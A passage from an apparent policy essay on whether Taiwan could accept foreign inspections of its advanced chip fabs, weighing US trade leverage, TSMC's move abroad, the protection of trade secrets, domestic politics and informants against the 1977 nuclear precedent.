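When the United States made its demands in 1977, it could stop supplying Taiwan with reactor fuel with little harm to itself, and it needed nothing from Taiwan of comparable value. TSMC now makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. The American trade deficit with Taiwan rose from $73.7 billion in all of 2024 to $126.9 billion in the first eleven months of 2025. Reuters' *US, Taiwan finalise deal to cut tariffs, boost purchases of US goods* attributes the rise largely to imports of AI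 chips.

The United States still has other means of pressure. It remains Taiwan's main source of arms and its only plausible defender, and it is a very large market. The 2026 negotiations suggest that these give it considerable leverage. In January, Taiwanese companies committed to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026), and the Stimson Center reports that Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%.

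The value of that concession has been uncertain since. In February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the deal had reduced. In July Washington announced a 10% duty on certain Taiwanese goods, which Taiwan's vice premier said was not final (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026). On 25 November Washington proposed a rate of up to 15%, which cannot take effect before a public hearing on 25 January 2027. Chips would be among the exempt goods, presumably because American companies would pay much of the cost of a duty on them.

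Taiwan would have reason to question the value of a U.S. promise made in exchange for inspections. Officials could write part of that promise into the trade agreement, under which Washington "will take into account" Taiwan's work on economic security when considering tariff exceptions. A fixed tariff exemption for inspected chips would be more convincing than that wording.

The bargaining position will also change as TSMC builds abroad. It has promised $165 billion for Arizona, enough for six advanced fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. The January deal rewards such moves with a quota of duty-free chips from Taiwan equal to one and a half times what a company makes in the United States. The Bernstein analyst Mark Li calculated that the quota would cover all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan once 40% of its capacity was in the United States. The figure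 follows if the quota has to cover everything TSMC still makes on the island. With s as the American share of capacity:

1.5 × s = 1 − s, so s = 40%

TSMC is a long way from that. The Taipei Times called it impractical to move a significant part of the industry in three years, because Taiwan had spent three decades building it. TSMC's first fab in Japan and the one it is building in Germany matter less here, because they are for older types of chips used in cars and industrial equipment.

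Each advanced fab in Arizona would make the United States less dependent on Taiwan and better able to put pressure on it. It would also reduce the share of the world's chip output that inspectors in Taiwan could see. The two governments would probably reach a bargain most easily while Taiwan can still demand something in return, which is also when inspections there would be most useful.

### Secrets, voters and informants

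TSMC's customers trust it with their designs because it does not compete with them. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *How Canada and Taiwan Can Team Up on AI* credits this model for much of Taiwan's success. A leak through an inspector could therefore damage the whole business. The IAEA's general rules also require it to protect nuclear operators' secrets, but inspectors can learn far less from a fuel pond than from a chip production line.

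Inspectors could verify production with limited access to a factory's confidential information. Instruments could record how many wafers pass a point without recording the machine settings. A small group with no ties to the industry could compare designs with finished chips in a room at the factory and take away only a yes or no on whether they match. Yields are harder to keep confidential, because inspectors need them to calculate how many working chips the wafers produce.

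Article 4.4 of the trade agreement is also an obstacle, because it forbids Taiwan from requiring American companies to give access to proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. It has an exception for regulators who need to examine software source code, but no clear exception for chip designs. If Taiwan required Nvidia to register its designs with inspectors, Nvidia could complain that this broke the agreement, so AIT and TECRO would have to add an exception.

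An elected government could not accept terms in secret, as Chiang Ching-kuo did in 1977. The opposition-controlled legislature would expect to vote on a chip agreement. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's political institutions 'failing' under divided government* (2026) quotes an American scholar who described a political deadlock that exposes weaknesses in the institutions themselves. Many voters already fear that the United States will hollow out the chip industry, and they could see foreign inspectors in TSMC's fabs as the next step.

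Supporters could answer that a treaty without Taiwan might cut off its supply of machines, and that inspection has improved Taiwan's standing before. The Nuclear Safety Commission presents the early acceptance of wider IAEA powers as evidence of Taiwan's "openness and transparency". Public approval would take longer to win than Chiang's did. An agreement that voters, journalists and opposition parties know about would be harder to evade in secret, but also easier to repeal.

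Even good access would not remove the need for informants, since it was one at INER who told the United States what to look for in 1988. Scher and Thiergart include interviews with employees among the methods for inspecting fabs. A large diversion of chips might involve production planners, packaging staff, shippers and the buyer's engineers. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, then:

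chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 50 people the chance is about 39%, and with 200 it is about 87%. The real figures would probably be lower, because organisers choose people they trust and tell the others little, as INER's leaders did in 1977.

An engineer who described production records to a foreign inspector might also break Taiwan's laws on trade secrets. The agreement would need to make such reports lawful, protect the engineer's job and provide a way to contact the agency without going through the company or either government.
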